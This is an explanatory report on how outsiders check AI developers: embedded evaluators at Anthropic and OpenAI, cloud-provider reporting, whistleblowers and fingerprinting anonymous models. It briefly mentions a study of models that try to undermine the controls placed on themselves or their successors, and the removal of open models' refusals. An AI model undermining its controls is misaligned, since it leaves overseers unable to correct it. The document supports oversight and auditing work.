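An evaluator who arrives for one test may never hear about the developer's other models. Embedded evaluators work in a developer's offices for weeks or months, with access to internal systems and staff. Anthropic and OpenAI, which both keep their best models closed, pledged in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have prevented July's break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove each of a developer's safety claims. At Moonshot, for example, they could have tested the claim that removing hacking material had weakened K3.1 Pro as a hacking tool.

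Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six METR employees have company computers, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories set beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it finds the redactions justified.

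METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom at Anthropic. Others, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI's terms are stricter. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

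Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff get access to a handful of models for six weeks, starting in early December. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will report which requests OpenAI refused. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the unredacted findings.

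That last restriction would do the most harm at an open-weight company. If the company publishes the weights on launch day, the candidate is an internal model until then. The evaluators could warn the board before release, but they could warn the public only after people had started downloading the model.

Transluce itself says its access isn't "employee-level". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and Mowshowitz both conclude that OpenAI has fallen short of chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge, though Mowshowitz is glad the pilots are happening. The pilots do go further than most earlier work. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies shared their most capable internal models but approved which private information METR could disclose.

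Evaluators need enough time as well as access. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in spent six days at OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or overconfident.

Evaluators may also depend on the company for money. According to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture for its work as an embedded evaluator, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

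### Finding training runs that nobody announced

Outsiders can sometimes learn about a training run from sources other than the developer's management, such as the company that rents out the chips. K3 took roughly 1.9 × 10^25 operations to train, by the estimate used earlier for the EU's threshold. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and training might achieve 40% of that, so 10,000 such chips would need about 55 days. A cloud provider would notice a customer using that many chips for almost two months.

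A cloud provider wouldn't necessarily know whether a customer was using its chips to train a new model or to answer requests for existing ones. It would have a reason to ask, but it couldn't tell how capable the new model was or whether the customer would publish it. Chip makers know even less, because they usually see who bought the hardware but not how the buyer uses it.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it a year later. The rule would also have missed developers that split a training run between several providers, own their chips or train abroad. China Telecom pre-trained Xing4.1-Preview on Huawei chips, so no American company would have had anything to report.

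Employees can reveal things that no cloud provider knows, such as a test that the company repeated until the model passed or a last-minute change to the weights. California's whistleblower protections, and those that start in Illinois in January 2027, offer little to an engineer in Beijing. Even in California, officials would have to check an employee's claim within days to learn anything before the company uploads the weights.

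An episode at OpenAI shows why employees may hesitate to speak to outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the company fired three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. Such fear would make embedded evaluation less useful even if OpenAI's account is correct.

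Public signals are easy to collect. A research paper can reveal a training method, and a job advertisement can suggest that a company is preparing a larger training run. Companies also announce plans, as Alibaba did for its next, larger models. But outsiders can learn little from these signals about what the next model will be able to do or when its weights will be released.

Anonymous models are more informative because people can test them. Developers sometimes put a model on a public site under an invented name before launch. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) describes a procedure for identifying the developer. The auditor recovers old descriptions of the model from web archives, compares its technical settings with those of known models, measures how it handles inputs of different lengths and asks it probing questions. On 23 August 2026 this procedure linked a model called Ox Alpha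 to Z.ai's GLM-5.3 line. But nobody published a digital fingerprint of that prediction that day, so outsiders can't be certain when it was made. A host can also forge some of the data the procedure relies on.

### Which methods people have used

| Method | Can it reveal undisclosed runs? | Can it link the tested and released models? | Can it confirm the tests? | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
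| Full-access audit | No | Yes, with fingerprints | Yes | Parts of it, mostly on closed models |
| Fingerprint matching | No | Yes | No | Common for software and downloads; no well-known case tied to an outside test before release |
| Test in an enclave | No | Yes | Yes, but not their quality | Llama 3.1 prototype in 2025, Gemini pilot in 2026 |
| Embedded evaluators | Often | Yes, with fingerprints | Often | Under way at Anthropic; pilots starting at OpenAI |
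| Signed training records | Only runs on the same system | Yes | No | Prototypes and proposals |
| Reports by cloud providers | Large runs | No | No | Proposal |
| Whistleblowers | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Legal protection in California |
| Public signals | Sometimes | Rarely | No | Regular use, with uncertain results |

For an open-weight model, the most useful combination would be a full-access audit and published fingerprints. It needs no new technology, and the fingerprints add less than an hour of work. Embedded evaluators would be the best addition because they are the most likely to find a model the company hasn't mentioned.

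### Theft, secrets and developers out of reach

An audit gives more people access to unreleased weights, so it increases the risk of theft. Since the developer plans to publish the candidate model anyway, the copy that evaluators retrained for misuse is usually the greater danger. The developer should delete that copy when the audit ends.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that companies also fear embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Proposed protections include having company employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. As late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people familiar with the talks. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions.

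Some of this secrecy is hard to avoid because, as one person told Reuters, the facts a company wants to protect are often the ones an evaluator needs to judge the risk. Open-weight developers have fewer facts to protect. Anthropic keeps details of its models' architecture from METR, while anyone who downloads K3 can see how it is built. The training data and methods remain secret, but evaluators could inspect them on the developer's computers without taking copies.

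A start-up with ten employees can't host six evaluators for four months, but it can freeze its files and list their fingerprints. As with other long tests, public institutes could pay for full audits and reserve them for models that may be more capable than existing open ones.

None of this can force a developer to take part. A company in Beijing can refuse an American or British audit, and neither government could easily punish it for lying. An evaluator from a third country, working remotely on the company's servers, might be acceptable to both sides. Singapore's institute has already taken part in the Google pilot.

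Secure hardware might also help evaluators who don't trust the developer, but they would still have to trust the chip maker. American evaluators might doubt a signature from a Huawei chip, and Chinese developers might not want to put unreleased weights into an American one. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' chips and letting each side choose which signature to believe. But a security flaw in any of those chips could leak the weights or the test questions.

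Open weights make a developer's claims much easier to check after release. Trask and colleagues say evaluators can trivially download an open model and test it privately on their own machines. Evaluators can also compare the files with any fingerprints published earlier, repeat the developer's tests if the questions are available, and try to remove the model's refusals. Casper and colleagues report that researchers have reconstructed family trees of models from the weights alone, which can expose a parent model that the developer didn't credit.

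A developer that exaggerates an open model's safety is therefore more likely to be caught than one that exaggerates a closed model's, but by then people already have copies of the open model. Some claims still can't be checked, such as Moonshot's score for the unrestricted version of K3.1 Pro, because Moonshot never published that version.
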